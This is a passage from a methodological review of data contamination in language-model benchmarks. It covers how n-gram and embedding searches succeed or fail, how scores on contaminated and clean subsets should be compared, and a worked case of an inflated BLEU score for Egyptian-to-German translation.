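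A different kind of false alarm occurs when the training data contain the test source, such as a snippet of a news article, but not a translation of it. Idahl and colleagues flagged 34,969 English documents across all their benchmarks. Of these, 51 matched FLORES and 23,275 matched BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a passage from Wikipedia. Most of the BoolQ matches probably contained text copied from Wikipedia, but neither the questions nor the answers.

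Developers try to filter out such hits by discounting common text. Idahl and colleagues ignored shared n-grams that occurred ten or more times in the corpus. *MixtureVitae* describes removing boilerplate and exam instructions, then any 13-gram that appears in both the training and test portions of a benchmark. The method in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, starts from one shared n-gram and extends it in both directions until the text no longer matches any test item. It then adds up the shared n-grams, giving more weight to rare ones.

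These filters are a problem for formulaic text, because a rule that ignores frequent n-grams skips the most repeated sentences, which a model is most likely to memorise. The same rule would skip a whole test set if ten websites had copied it. For translation, it may be safer to keep the frequent matches and record how often each one occurs.

### Misses

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword test questions, then checked whether a search could still find them. For three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a 10-gram search found none of the reworded questions or Chinese translations. Yet training on reworded questions raised the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open language model, from 54.8% to 85.9%.

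The complete failure of the search is less informative than it looks, because the researchers asked for another rewording whenever a search could detect one. Their experiment shows that undetectable versions are easy to make and that a model can learn from them, but not how often they arise by accident. The model was also trained on the reworded questions 16 times, far more exposure than a stray copy in a web crawl would give.

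Spiesberger and colleagues looked for accidental cases by searching part of Olmo 3's training data for equivalents of items in two programming tests, CodeForces and MBPP. They picked candidates by similarity of meaning and used a language model to judge them. None of the published decontamination rules they tried would have removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. However, in 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems were different but had the same solution method, which nobody would expect a text search to detect. The 15% of CodeForces pairs that were nearly word-for-word copies are more worrying. The best rule would have missed more than half of these copies even if it had removed nothing else.

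*TRACER* (2026) also reports that, for programming tasks, existing methods found only 17% to 58% of the training tasks that overlapped in meaning with a test task. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that accepts similar words as well as identical ones. This search flagged 36 benchmark items that an exact search had not flagged. The researchers checked these items by hand, since looser matching also produces more false alarms.

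Anthropic found that its filters had failed to remove reworded questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from its training data, along with official solutions and answers written by models. On one question, Claude Opus 4.5 made a mistake in its working and arrived at the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but then gave the correct answer, 237.

This history makes low overlap hard to interpret when the training data are synthetic. *CHIMERA* (2026), for example, reports almost no shared 8-grams or 13-grams between its machine-written training questions and two benchmarks, and concludes that contamination is unlikely to explain its gains. This is good evidence against widespread copying but weak evidence against rewording, which is what one would expect from a language model that had been trained on the benchmark.

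Translation also hides test items. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that training four models on Arabic versions of MMLU questions raised their scores on the English originals. An embedding model, which represents a text's meaning as a vector, can find such copies if it covers both languages. Yang and colleagues found that an English embedding model was almost useless on Chinese versions of test questions, while a multilingual one worked well on them but missed most of the reworded English questions about American history. Their most reliable method retrieved the nearest matches by embedding and had GPT-4 judge each pair.

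Failing to find a paraphrase in the training data probably matters less for a BLEU score than for a multiple-choice test. A reworded question still has the same correct answer, but a model that has stored a reworded reference translation gains little, because BLEU measures overlap with the wording of the actual reference. Formatting differences are more serious for translation, because a stray line break or a different way of writing numbers can prevent a match while leaving the reference's wording almost intact.

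A search sometimes misses test items because nobody ran it on the right file. The Greek model's developers had checked most of their sources but not a pool of logic puzzles, which they assumed was used only for testing. Of the 450 test puzzles, 175 shared a 13-gram with the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise found exact copies of at least 49.5% of another puzzle test in Olmo 3's training data, although its developers had run a decontamination procedure. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error.

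### Contamination that no text search can find

*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to a test item. This includes cases where a search of the training data would find no matching text.

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by what has leaked into the training data. Direct contamination is a leak of the test item in any version, including a paraphrase or a translation, so a better search could in principle find it. Derivative contamination is a leak of the material behind the item. They say that text overlap won't reveal derivative contamination, but translation is partly an exception, because test sources are often copied straight from published articles, which a search will find. The search won't find a bilingual report of the same event that shares no sentence with the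 test, although the model could learn from it how to translate the names and technical terms.

Their temporal category covers questions whose answers became known before the model's training ended. This matters mainly for forecasting, since a translation doesn't depend on how events turn out. Distributional contamination, where the item is new but its pattern is familiar, is more relevant. For example, a medical recipe may name a new ingredient in an instruction that appears many times in the training data. Every n-gram that includes the ingredient may be new, but the model can translate the rest of the sentence largely from memory.

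Finally, a model may get the answer during the test. A translation system with web access could look up the source sentence, find the published reference and copy it. The evidence would be in the log of pages the system opened, not in the training data.

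## What a score gap between contaminated and clean subsets shows

Once a search has sorted the test items into a contaminated subset and a clean one, a researcher can score the model on each and compare the results. This needs no further training, and developers of large language models have done it since at least 2020. If the model does better on the contaminated items, the reason may be that it saw them in training, that sentences that turn up in training data are easier to translate than sentences that don't, or both.

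### The quantities

The subset gap is the score on the contaminated subset minus the score on the clean subset. The estimated performance gain is the score on the whole test minus the score on the clean subset. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) introduced this name, but developers had already reported the same difference.

For a metric that averages over items, the two are closely related. Let c be the share of items in the contaminated subset, C their average score and K the average score of the clean items. The whole test then scores cC + (1 − c)K, and subtracting K gives:

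estimated performance gain = c × (C − K) = c × subset gap

The estimated gain is a better guide than the gap to how far a published score could be off, because a large gap on very few items hardly affects the total. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, gives an extreme example. The search flagged 2 of 374 SAT analogy questions. The model got both right and 65.6% of the rest, so the gap was 34 points but the estimated gain was only 0.2 points.

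A bootstrap interval shows how much the gap might vary with a different sample of test items. The researcher draws items at random from each subset, with replacement, until each sample is as large as the original subset, and then recalculates the gap. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the test contains several sentences from each document, it is better to draw whole documents, because sentences from the same document tend to be similar in difficulty.

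Singh and colleagues use a z-score instead, which divides the estimated gain by a standard error:

z = estimated performance gain ÷ (σ / √N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the whole test and N is the number of clean items. A value above about 2 is conventionally considered significant. This test is fairly cautious because the clean items are part of the whole test, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

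### Exposure and difficulty in the same gap

Let C₀ be the score that the contaminated items would have got if the model had never seen them. Adding and subtracting C₀ splits the gap into two parts:

C − K = (C − C₀) + (C₀ − K)

The gap between the contaminated score C and the clean score K is the sum of two differences, C − C₀ and C₀ − K, where C₀ is the score the model would have got on the contaminated items without having seen them. C − C₀ is the effect of exposure, and C₀ − K is the difference in difficulty between the two subsets for a model that has seen neither. A researcher can measure C and K, but measuring C₀ would require a model trained without the contaminated items. The formula also assumes that the model got no help on the clean items. This may not hold if both subsets contain sentences from the same article, because a model can learn a name from one sentence and use it in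 another.

Suppose 30 of 100 test items are contaminated and score 70 on average, while the other 70 items score 40. The gap is 30 points. The whole test scores 49, so the estimated performance gain, the whole-test score minus the clean score, is 9. If the contaminated items would have scored 55 had the model not seen them, exposure accounts for 15 points of the gap and a difference in difficulty for the other 15. Without exposure, the whole test would have scored 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 40 = 44.5, so the inflation is 4.5 points, half the estimated gain.

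Other values of the unseen score fit the same measurements:

| Unseen score of the contaminated items | Effect of exposure | Difference in difficulty | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 55 | 15 | 15 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| 25 | 45 | −15 | 13.5 |

If the item scores have a standard deviation of 25 within each subset, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 19 to 41, and z is about 2.6. These figures are the same in every row. They make it unlikely that the gap is due to chance in which items were in the test, but they do not show what caused it.

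The estimated gain equals the inflation only if the two subsets would have been equally difficult without contamination. The clean score also cannot serve as a corrected score for the whole test. In the second row, reporting 40 instead of 49 would understate the model's ability by 4.5 points.

Flagged and unflagged items can differ greatly in difficulty. On one of GPT-3's anagram tests, the model solved 76.2% of the 705 flagged items and 37.4% of the others. When Brown and colleagues looked at the flagged items, they mostly found palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", which are easier whether or not the model has seen them before. In translation, stock phrases are easy and also likely to recur in training data, so the gaps of 29 to 47 points that Toutou and colleagues report for Egyptian may also reflect differences in difficulty. Flagged items can also be harder than the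 rest. A rule that flags a sentence for a single matching n-gram is more likely to flag long sentences, because they contain more n-grams, and long sentences are often harder to translate.

### When the search makes mistakes

So far the example has assumed that the search found exactly the items the model saw. Suppose instead that a share u of the flagged items and a share v of the unflagged items were really in the training data. If all items are equally difficult and exposure adds E points to each one the model saw, then:

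subset gap = (u − v) × E

The table applies this to 100 items that would each score 45 if the model had not seen them. The model saw 30 of them and gained 15 points on each, so in every row the whole test scores 49.5, an inflation of 4.5 points.

| Search result | Items flagged | Flagged score | Clean score | Gap | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
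| Misses 10 of the 30 | 20 | 60.0 | 46.9 | 13.1 | 2.6 |
| Adds 30 false alarms | 60 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Makes both kinds of error | 50 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

False alarms halve the gap but leave the estimated gain unchanged, because the clean subset still contains only unseen items. Misses lower the estimated gain because they leave exposed items in the clean subset, which raises its score. Missing a third of the exposed items lowers the estimated gain by 42%.

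It therefore seems better to flag too many items than too few when estimating inflation. Brown and colleagues took this approach because they wanted a clean subset they could trust, even if many of the flagged items were not contaminated. But false alarms also shrink the clean subset. On QuAC, a test of answering questions in a conversation, their search left only 38 clean items out of 7,353. GPT-3 scored 54.1 on those and 44.3 on the rest, but with so few clean items, the gap is very weak evidence about contamination. False alarms also aren't usually random. If they are unusually easy or hard items, removing them changes the difficulty of the clean subset.

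### GPT-3's translation scores

OpenAI meant to remove test items from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in, and the company decided that retraining would cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead compared scores on the contaminated and clean subsets.

For each test, they chose an n-gram length of up to 13 words, based on how short the test's items were, and flagged any item that shared at least one n-gram of that length with the training data. The length was 12 for the German and Romanian tests and 13 for the French one. The table gives the BLEU scores for these tests, and the last two columns are calculated from those scores.

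| Direction and WMT year | Share flagged | Flagged | Clean | Whole test | Gap | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 2016 | 25% | 47.4 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| English to German, 2016 | 25% | 32.6 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Romanian to English, 2016 | 21% | 40.4 | 41.6 | 41.3 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| English to Romanian, 2016 | 21% | 24.9 | 26.1 | 25.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
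| French to English, 2014 | 14% | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| English to French, 2014 | 14% | 38.3 | 40.3 | 39.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |

The German result looks like contamination, so Brown and colleagues inspected the matches. The flagged examples matched text in one language only, mostly snippets about events in the news, and none contained a sentence paired with its translation. This rules out recall of stored sentence pairs, at least for the matches they found. GPT-3's training data could still have included the English side of some test pairs, making those references easier to produce. The larger gap for translation into English would fit that explanation, but Romanian to English shows no such benefit.

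The four negative gaps probably arose because the flagged Romanian and French sentences were somewhat harder than the clean ones, since seeing part of a test item should rarely make a model translate it worse. If differences in difficulty can lower the gap by a point or two, they could also raise it, and so could account for a good part of the German gap.

BLEU complicates the comparison because it pools its counts over the whole test, which gives long sentences more weight. The average of the German-to-English subset scores, weighted by number of sentences, is 42.4, while the score on the whole test is 43.0. The difference could be explained if the flagged sentences were about one and a half times as long as the others. That is plausible because the rule flags any sentence with a matching 12-gram, and longer sentences contain more 12-grams.

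Multiplying the gap by the share flagged would then give an estimated gain of 1.6, but the measured gain is 2.2. For BLEU, researchers therefore need to score the whole test set and the clean subset directly, and recalculate BLEU from the pooled counts in each bootstrap repeat. An average of sentence-level COMET scores avoids this mismatch.

### Choosing a matching rule by the gain it produces

Singh and colleagues assume that a good matching rule should flag the items on which the model had an advantage. Their Contamination Threshold Analysis Method, or ConTAM, gives every item a contamination score between 0 and 1. It then lowers the flagging threshold step by step and plots the estimated performance gain against the share of the test flagged at each threshold.

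They compared four rules on 13 benchmarks and seven models from two families with known training data, Llama 1 and Pythia.

| Rule | What the score measures | Combinations with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram match, based on PaLM's rule | Share of the item's n-grams found in the training data | 37 |
| Token match, based on GPT-3's rule | Share of the item's tokens that lie in any matching n-gram | 36 |
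| Token extend, based on Llama 2's rule | The same, after extending each match as far as it will go | 33 |
| Longest match, their own rule | Share of the item's tokens in the single longest matching run | 54 |

Only the longest-match rule detected a significant gain on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH and the programming test MBPP. Items in these tests contain many ordinary phrases, and longest match does not add up their scattered matches. It did worse on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the right ending for a short passage.

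The length of the n-gram also affected the results. For the largest Llama model on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, going from 8-grams to 10-grams cut the share of items with any match from 67.9% to 33.8% and lowered the largest estimated gain. Ignoring matches that occurred only once in the training data had a similar effect. Singh and colleagues conclude that earlier checks probably missed many contaminated items and so underestimated the effect of contamination. For the largest Llama model, they estimate gains of 18 points on HumanEval, another programming test, and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

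This conclusion assumes that the estimated gain is a benefit of exposure, which ConTAM cannot establish. The score on the whole test stays fixed as the threshold moves, so the estimated gain rises whenever the newly flagged items score above the average of the clean subset they leave. A rule that simply flagged easy items would therefore produce a large estimated gain. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think such a rule would be unlikely to work across many benchmarks. That is some reassurance, but on any benchmark, items about topics common on the web may be both easier for a model and more likely to match training data.

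They also take a falling curve as a sign of false alarms, but false alarms of average difficulty would leave the curve flat. A fall means the newly flagged items score below the remaining clean ones, possibly because they are harder.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge a single match. A GSM8K question concerns a boy who has to assemble 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data is only the phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles". The training text has 84 cars instead of 57, so it is presumably a variant of the same problem. The two larger Llama models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. This could be because only the larger models had memorised the variant, or because they were better at arithmetic.

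Selecting the threshold with the largest gain also biases the estimate upward. Suppose exposure had no effect, and a researcher tried ten thresholds that gave independent estimates, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The largest of the ten estimates would average about 2.3 points. Real thresholds flag overlapping sets of items, so the bias is smaller but still upward.

The choice of rule and threshold can greatly change what a search flags. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports results for training documents that might overlap with SQuAD, a reading test. A version of Llama 2's rule flagged 76% of the documents at a threshold of 70%, and 43% at 80%. PaLM's rule, with similar settings, flagged less than 0.1%.

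One way to remove the selection bias is to choose the threshold on half of the test items and measure the gain on the other half. Another is to shuffle the contamination scores among the items many times and repeat the threshold search each time, which shows how large a gain chance alone would produce. Neither method corrects for a difference in difficulty between the contaminated and clean subsets.

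### Large gains and negligible ones

Meta used a similar procedure for Llama 3 in 2024. It scored each test item by the share of its tokens that were part of an 8-gram that also appeared in the training data. For each benchmark, it then chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain across three sizes of the model. The table gives some of the results for the largest size, with the gap worked out from the other two columns.

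| Benchmark | Share flagged | Estimated gain | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 41.0 | 43 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.3 | 17 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.1 | 15 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 0.8 | 2 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 1.3 | 3 |

Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people have searched for online, has almost as many flagged items as PIQA but hardly any estimated gain. The share of items flagged is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the score. The matching text in a factual question may be only common wording, without the answer. Alternatively, the flagged questions may have been harder, which would hide a benefit from exposure.

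The high figures for HellaSwag and PIQA could arise without the model remembering the test items. In Singh and colleagues' evaluation, the model chose between answers on these two tests by the probability it assigned to each answer's text. A phrase from the correct answer that is common in the training data could therefore raise the score, even if it appears only in unrelated documents. Singh and colleagues question whether such matches should count as contamination.

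The 41-point figure for BIG-Bench Hard depends on the 5% of items that were clean. Since the benchmark combines many kinds of task, those items may come mainly from a few difficult ones. Meta gave no estimate for MMLU and several other tests because 8-gram matching flagged too many items for a usable comparison.

People outside the companies can also make such splits if they can guess what the training data contains. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched the web for items from six multiple-choice tests, then checked whether the pages they found were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of many models' training text. They flagged an item if a page matched it closely enough, and noted whether the page also contained the answer.

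Four of the models had the same search period, so their clean and contaminated subsets should be the same. The table gives the score gap, in percentage points, between items found with their answers and clean items.

| Model | C-Eval | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 14.0 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 3.8 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −1.1 | −2.1 | −0.4 |

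C-Eval consists of Chinese examination questions. If the contaminated questions were just easier, all four models should have done better on them, but Mistral did slightly worse, so exposure is a more likely explanation for Yi's 14-point gap. This comparison isn't decisive, because Mistral was trained mainly on English, and questions that are easy for a model with good Chinese may not be easy for Mistral. Li and colleagues also could not confirm which pages any of these developers had used.

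Their most quoted English result is less certain. In the main comparison, Llama 2 70B has a gap of about 7 points on HellaSwag, close to the figure Meta had reported for that model. But in an appendix, the score is higher on clean items (88.5%) than on items found with their answers (87.0%). Which subset scores higher evidently depends on details of the split or the scoring.

### Why a zero gap does not clear a test set

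If an entire test file leaks into the training data but the search finds only half of it, the items labelled clean were exposed too. In the formula for search errors, u and v are then both 1, so the gap is zero however much exposure helped. This could easily happen if the training data contained the other half with different formatting.

A difference in difficulty between the subsets can also hide a real effect of contamination. If the contaminated items would have scored 25 unseen and exposure added 15 points, their score would match a clean score of 40. Exposure also adds little when a model can already answer nearly every item. Singh and colleagues think this is why larger Llama models gained less from contamination on TriviaQA, a quiz test, and on some other benchmarks where they scored highly.

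A weak model may show no score gap even when the test data is contaminated. The Pythia models showed no significant gain on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP, although the loosest settings flagged up to about 90% of some of these tests as contaminated. The models may have been too weak to benefit from the overlap, and a stronger model trained on the same data might have scored higher because of it.

A stable score can hide a lot of contamination. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, trained nine kinds of neural network to classify brain scans by tumour type. In the most widely used dataset, 460 of the 1,600 test images had a near-identical copy in the training data. Removing those images raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) by only 0.009.

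Removing the duplicates left two other problems. The remaining images were far from independent of the training data. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to a patient, and for 192 of them the training data contained another image of the same patient. They also found that a simple classifier using only properties of the image file, such as its size and compression settings, could tell images with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy of 0.959. The two groups of images had come from different sources.

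The networks may not have memorised individual scans, since they trained for only 12 passes through the data, with random changes to the images. In that case the duplicates would have been harmless, but the score would still be poor evidence that the networks could recognise a tumour. A translation test has a similar weakness when its clean sentences come from the same documents as the training data.

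### Comparing items of the same kind

One way to reduce the difference in difficulty is to compare contaminated items only with clean items of similar length and genre. The researcher divides the test into groups, finds the gap in each, and weights it by wₛ, the share of the contaminated items that fall in group s:

adjusted gap = sum over groups of wₛ × (Cₛ − Kₛ)

The estimated inflation is the adjusted gap times c, the share of the whole test that is contaminated. The table splits the earlier example of 100 items by sentence length.

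| Group | Contaminated items | Their score | Clean items | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 24 | 75 | 14 | 60 |
| Long sentences | 6 | 50 | 56 | 35 |
| All | 30 | 70 | 70 | 40 |

The overall gap is 30, but in each group it is 15. The contaminated items score higher partly because most of them are short. The adjusted gap is 15, so the estimated inflation is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which is the true value.

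Comparing contaminated and clean items within the same group works if the contaminated items would have scored the same as the clean ones had the model not seen them in training. It also requires enough clean items in every group. A corpus of formulaic text may have no clean stock phrases to compare with the contaminated ones.

Adjusting for length and genre may also miss what makes the items different. Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, examined German-to-English test sentences that overlapped with PaLM's training data. The clean sentences appeared to be considerably harder, but adjusting for length would have changed almost nothing, because they averaged 23.8 tokens and the overlapping ones 23.0.

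### Regression on similarity

A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by using the degree of similarity between each test item and its closest match in the training data. A simple regression for item i is:

scoreᵢ = a + b × similarityᵢ + d × lengthᵢ + errorᵢ

The coefficient b estimates how much the score rises as similarity goes from 0 to 1 among items of the same length. The regression can also include other measures of difficulty, such as genre or word rarity. The estimated inflation is b times the average similarity, so if b is 12 and the average similarity is 0.4, the estimate is 4.8 points.

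This analysis assumes that items with equal values on the other terms would have scored the same if the model had not seen them, whatever their similarity. It also assumes that score changes linearly with similarity, which may be a poor assumption for translation. A model that has stored a reference may gain a lot on an exact copy and almost nothing on a sentence that shares half its words. Plotting the scores against similarity first would show whether they rise steadily or jump near a similarity of 1, as with the training-likeness curves that researchers use when they alter the source.

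Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy of Llama 2 70B against a similarity score of this kind and found that accuracy tended to rise with similarity on three of four tests. They attribute the rise to memorisation, but they did not adjust the plot for difficulty, so, as with a simple gap, the more similar examples may just have been easier.

### Subtracting the gap of an unexposed model

The most direct repair is to measure the difference in difficulty with another model. An unexposed reference model is a comparable model known not to have seen the test items. Any gap it shows between the two subsets cannot come from exposure, so the researcher subtracts it:

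adjusted gap = (C − K) for the model under test − (C − K) for the reference model

In the example of 100 items, a reference model might score 50 on the contaminated items and 35 on the clean ones. Subtracting this gap of 15 from the original gap of 30 leaves an adjusted gap of 15 and an estimated inflation of 4.5.

PaLM provides the best test of this method on translation. Its developers reported differences in BLEU between whole test sets and their clean subsets, and gave some evidence that memorisation was not the cause. Vilar and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google Translate as a baseline. PaLM scored 2.6 BLEU points lower on the clean subset than on the whole test set for German to English, but Google Translate also scored lower on the clean subset.

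Google Translate led PaLM by 1.5 points on the whole test and by 2.0 on the clean subset, so PaLM gained about 0.5 points from the overlap. The other 2.1 points of its apparent gain came from the difference in difficulty between the two sets. On the overlapping sentences alone, Google Translate led by only 0.4, which suggests that exposure raised PaLM's score on those sentences by about 1.6 points. For French to English, the two systems were nearly level on the whole test, but Google Translate led by 0.8 on the clean subset. On BLEURT, a trained metric similar to COMET, the overlap made little difference in either direction.

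These results suggest that simply comparing the two scores would have overstated PaLM's inflation for German about fivefold. They are weaker evidence about other models. The overlap was with the target side of the test data, which is a weaker form of exposure than seeing sentences with their translations. PaLM also dates from 2022, and a later model might memorise more.

The method assumes that the reference model has not seen the test items. Vilar and colleagues used Google Translate, and their only evidence for this assumption was personal communication. If the reference model has seen some of the items, its score gap includes an effect of exposure, and subtracting that gap removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

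Brown and colleagues made a rougher comparison of this kind on PIQA, where GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean subset than on the whole test. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. Since the smaller model had much less capacity to memorise, they took this as a sign that the flagged items were easier. However, the smaller model had also been exposed to contaminated data, and they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk because they couldn't prove their explanation.

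The other assumption is that the two subsets differ in difficulty by the same number of points for both models. A weak reference model may fail on nearly everything and so score almost as low on easy items as on hard ones. If its gap in the example were 5 instead of 15, the estimated inflation would be 7.5, well above the true 4.5. A reference model with a similar overall score and similar training languages is a better choice.

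Even two unexposed models may give conflicting results. Vangala and colleagues tried the correction on their brain scans with two models that had not trained on any of the datasets. BiomedCLIP, which is specialised for medical images, was 0.035 more accurate on the leaked images than on the clean ones, while the general-purpose model CLIP was 0.101 less accurate. The first result implied that the leaked images were easier and the second that they were harder, so the researchers abandoned the correction and reported the failure. Testing only one of the models would have given them a definite answer and no reason to doubt it.

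## A worked case: translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German

In 2024, De Cao and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 61.5 for translating Egyptian hieroglyphs into German in *Deep Learning Meets Egyptology*. They had fine-tuned M2M-100, a translation model for a hundred modern languages, on sentences from the Thesaurus Linguae Aegyptiae, a large digital collection of ancient Egyptian texts. That score would be high even for two modern languages with millions of sentence pairs, and this task has fewer than 20,000. When Toutou and colleagues ran the released model on the released test data in 2026, they got 37.0.

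Looking for the cause, they found that 16 of the 50 test items had German targets that also occurred in the training data. They concluded that this contamination inflates BLEU by 29 to 47 points. The overlap is real, but their own figures suggest a much smaller effect on the overall score and don't show how much of that effect comes from memorisation.

### Where the overlap came from

The dataset is small partly because about two-thirds of the German entries have no digital record of the hieroglyphs, only a transliteration that spells the Egyptian words in Latin letters. Removing those entries leaves 18,669 training pairs, 75 validation pairs and 50 test pairs. The models receive the hieroglyphs as Gardiner codes, which identify each sign by a letter and a number.

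The corpus was evidently split by sentence, since all 33 documents that supply test sentences also supply training sentences. One of these documents supplies 5 test items and 804 training pairs. In the validation set, 23 of the 75 targets (31%) also occur in the training data, almost the same share as in the test set (32%). The similar rates suggest that the overlap comes from repetition throughout the corpus rather than an unlucky choice of test items.

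Of the 16 repeated targets, 13 are medical instructions such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk"), a kind of phrase that recurs dozens of times in the training data. Of the other three, two are stock phrases from narratives and one is religious.

### The scores on each subset

Toutou and colleagues tested five models. The first was the released model, and they trained the second with the original script and its default settings. They trained the other three with a newer recipe. Two of these were versions of M2M-100 with different learning rates ("Hybrid" and "Conservative"), and the third was mBART-50, a larger translation model with a different architecture. The table gives the BLEU scores, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

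| Model | All 50 items | 16 contaminated | 34 clean | Subset gap | All minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 37.0 | 60.3 [37.9, 88.0] | 30.9 [16.2, 43.6] | 29.4 | 6.1 |
| Original script | 42.2 | 77.5 [51.5, 93.4] | 33.8 [20.1, 48.2] | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| M2M-100 Hybrid | 46.8 | 83.8 [62.5, 100.0] | 37.3 [23.6, 49.8] | 46.5 | 9.5 |
| M2M-100 Conservative | 47.3 | 77.9 [59.2, 92.8] | 39.2 [25.0, 50.9] | 38.7 | 8.1 |
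| mBART-50 | 41.9 | 72.8 [55.7, 92.4] | 33.7 [18.3, 47.1] | 39.1 | 8.2 |

COMET scores follow the same pattern. The contaminated items scored between 0.871 and 0.924 and the clean ones between 0.622 and 0.676, with gaps of 0.22 to 0.26. On chrF++, the gaps were 31 to 38 points.

Toutou and colleagues state that the contaminated and clean intervals do not overlap for any model. This is true of four models, but the released model's intervals overlap between 37.9 and 43.6. This overlap does not rule out a difference. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the released model's gap is about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline, while the other gaps are more than three standard errors from zero.

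They also take the agreement among five models as a sign that the problem lies in the dataset rather than in any one model. That is reasonable, but all five models were trained on much the same corpus and translated the same 50 sentences. If the 16 formulas are easier than the other sentences, every model should score higher on them, whether or not it has memorised anything.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

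The subset gap is 29 to 47 points, but the estimated performance gain, in the last column of the table, is 6.1 to 9.5 points. The estimated gain is the better guide to the effect on a published score, if the formulas weren't easier to begin with.

The estimated gain is also smaller than expected from the share of contaminated items. For the Conservative model, 32% of the 38.7-point gap is 12.4 points, but the score falls by only 8.1. The contaminated targets are shorter than the clean ones, averaging 4.1 words compared with 5.8, so they make up nearly a third of the items but only about a quarter of the words in BLEU's pooled counts.

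Neither figure explains the 24.5-point gap between the reported 61.5 and the 37.0 that Toutou and colleagues obtained. They checked this by simulation, drawing sets of the Conservative model's actual translations that contained different shares of contaminated items and scoring each set.

| Share of contaminated items | Simulated BLEU |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40.2 |
| 32% (as in the released test) | 46.5 |
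| 50% | 52.0 |
| 100% | 77.9 |

The Conservative model would score 61.5 only if roughly 70% of the test items were contaminated. The released model could not reach that score at any level of contamination, because it scores only 60.3 on the contaminated items.

The two evaluations must therefore differ in some other way, such as the test set, the model or the scoring method. Toutou and colleagues could not obtain the original test set or the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that produced the reported score. The released model's Hugging Face page, *hiero transformer*, links the model to the 2024 paper but doesn't identify the checkpoint.

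Chance in training may account for part of the difference. Toutou and colleagues trained a model with the original script, and it scored 5.2 points higher than the released one overall, 17.2 higher on the contaminated items and 2.9 higher on the clean ones. They attribute this to a different random seed or choice of checkpoint.

Their discussion describes the gap of 22 to 31 points between 61.5 and the clean scores as "plausible inflation". For the released model, the gap is 30.6 points. Only 6.1 of those come from dropping the contaminated items, and the other 24.5 are an unexplained difference between the two evaluations.

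### Whether the formulas were easier anyway

A medical instruction such as "be cooked" has a simple structure and a conventional German translation. The clean sentences contain more unusual material, and the models made the expected kinds of mistakes. One translated "hemsut", a goddess, as "ausreiß" ("escape"). Another output rendered "hundreds sacrifice to him" as "he counts to 100".

Toutou and colleagues sorted the errors on the clean items by hand. The most common were wrong technical terms (35%) and mix-ups between gods or other entities (24%), followed by reversed grammatical roles, wrong numbers and missing content. A model could make these mistakes because the sentences are hard, regardless of what it had memorised elsewhere.

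The short targets also make BLEU unstable. SacreBLEU counts the full stop as a token, so "Werde gekocht." has three tokens and no 4-gram, while "Werde fein zerrieben." has exactly one 4-gram. All 16 contaminated targets together have only about 30 4-grams. A model that wrote "Werde fein zermahlen." instead, which means nearly the same, would lose that sentence's only 4-gram match and both of its 3-gram matches. The gap also appears in chrF++, so it is not just an artefact of counting 4-grams, but its size in BLEU points depends on a handful of words.

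Comparing scores within one genre would remove some of the difference in difficulty. About 14 of the 34 clean items are medical or magical, nearly as many as the contaminated medical formulas, but Toutou and colleagues do not report their scores separately. Dropping the 16 contaminated items also changes what the test measures, because it cuts the medical share from a little over half to 41%.

Toutou and colleagues compare degrees of overlap. Of the 34 clean items, 9 are "soft" matches, which share at least 70% of their character 8-grams with the training targets. If exposure drives the scores, soft matches should score between the exact matches and the rest. They say this happened for all five models. But the Conservative model, the only one for which they give the figures, scored 77.9 on exact matches, 35.3 on soft matches and 39.6 on the other 25 clean items. Nine sentences are too few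 to show that partial overlap doesn't help, but these scores don't support the idea that it does.

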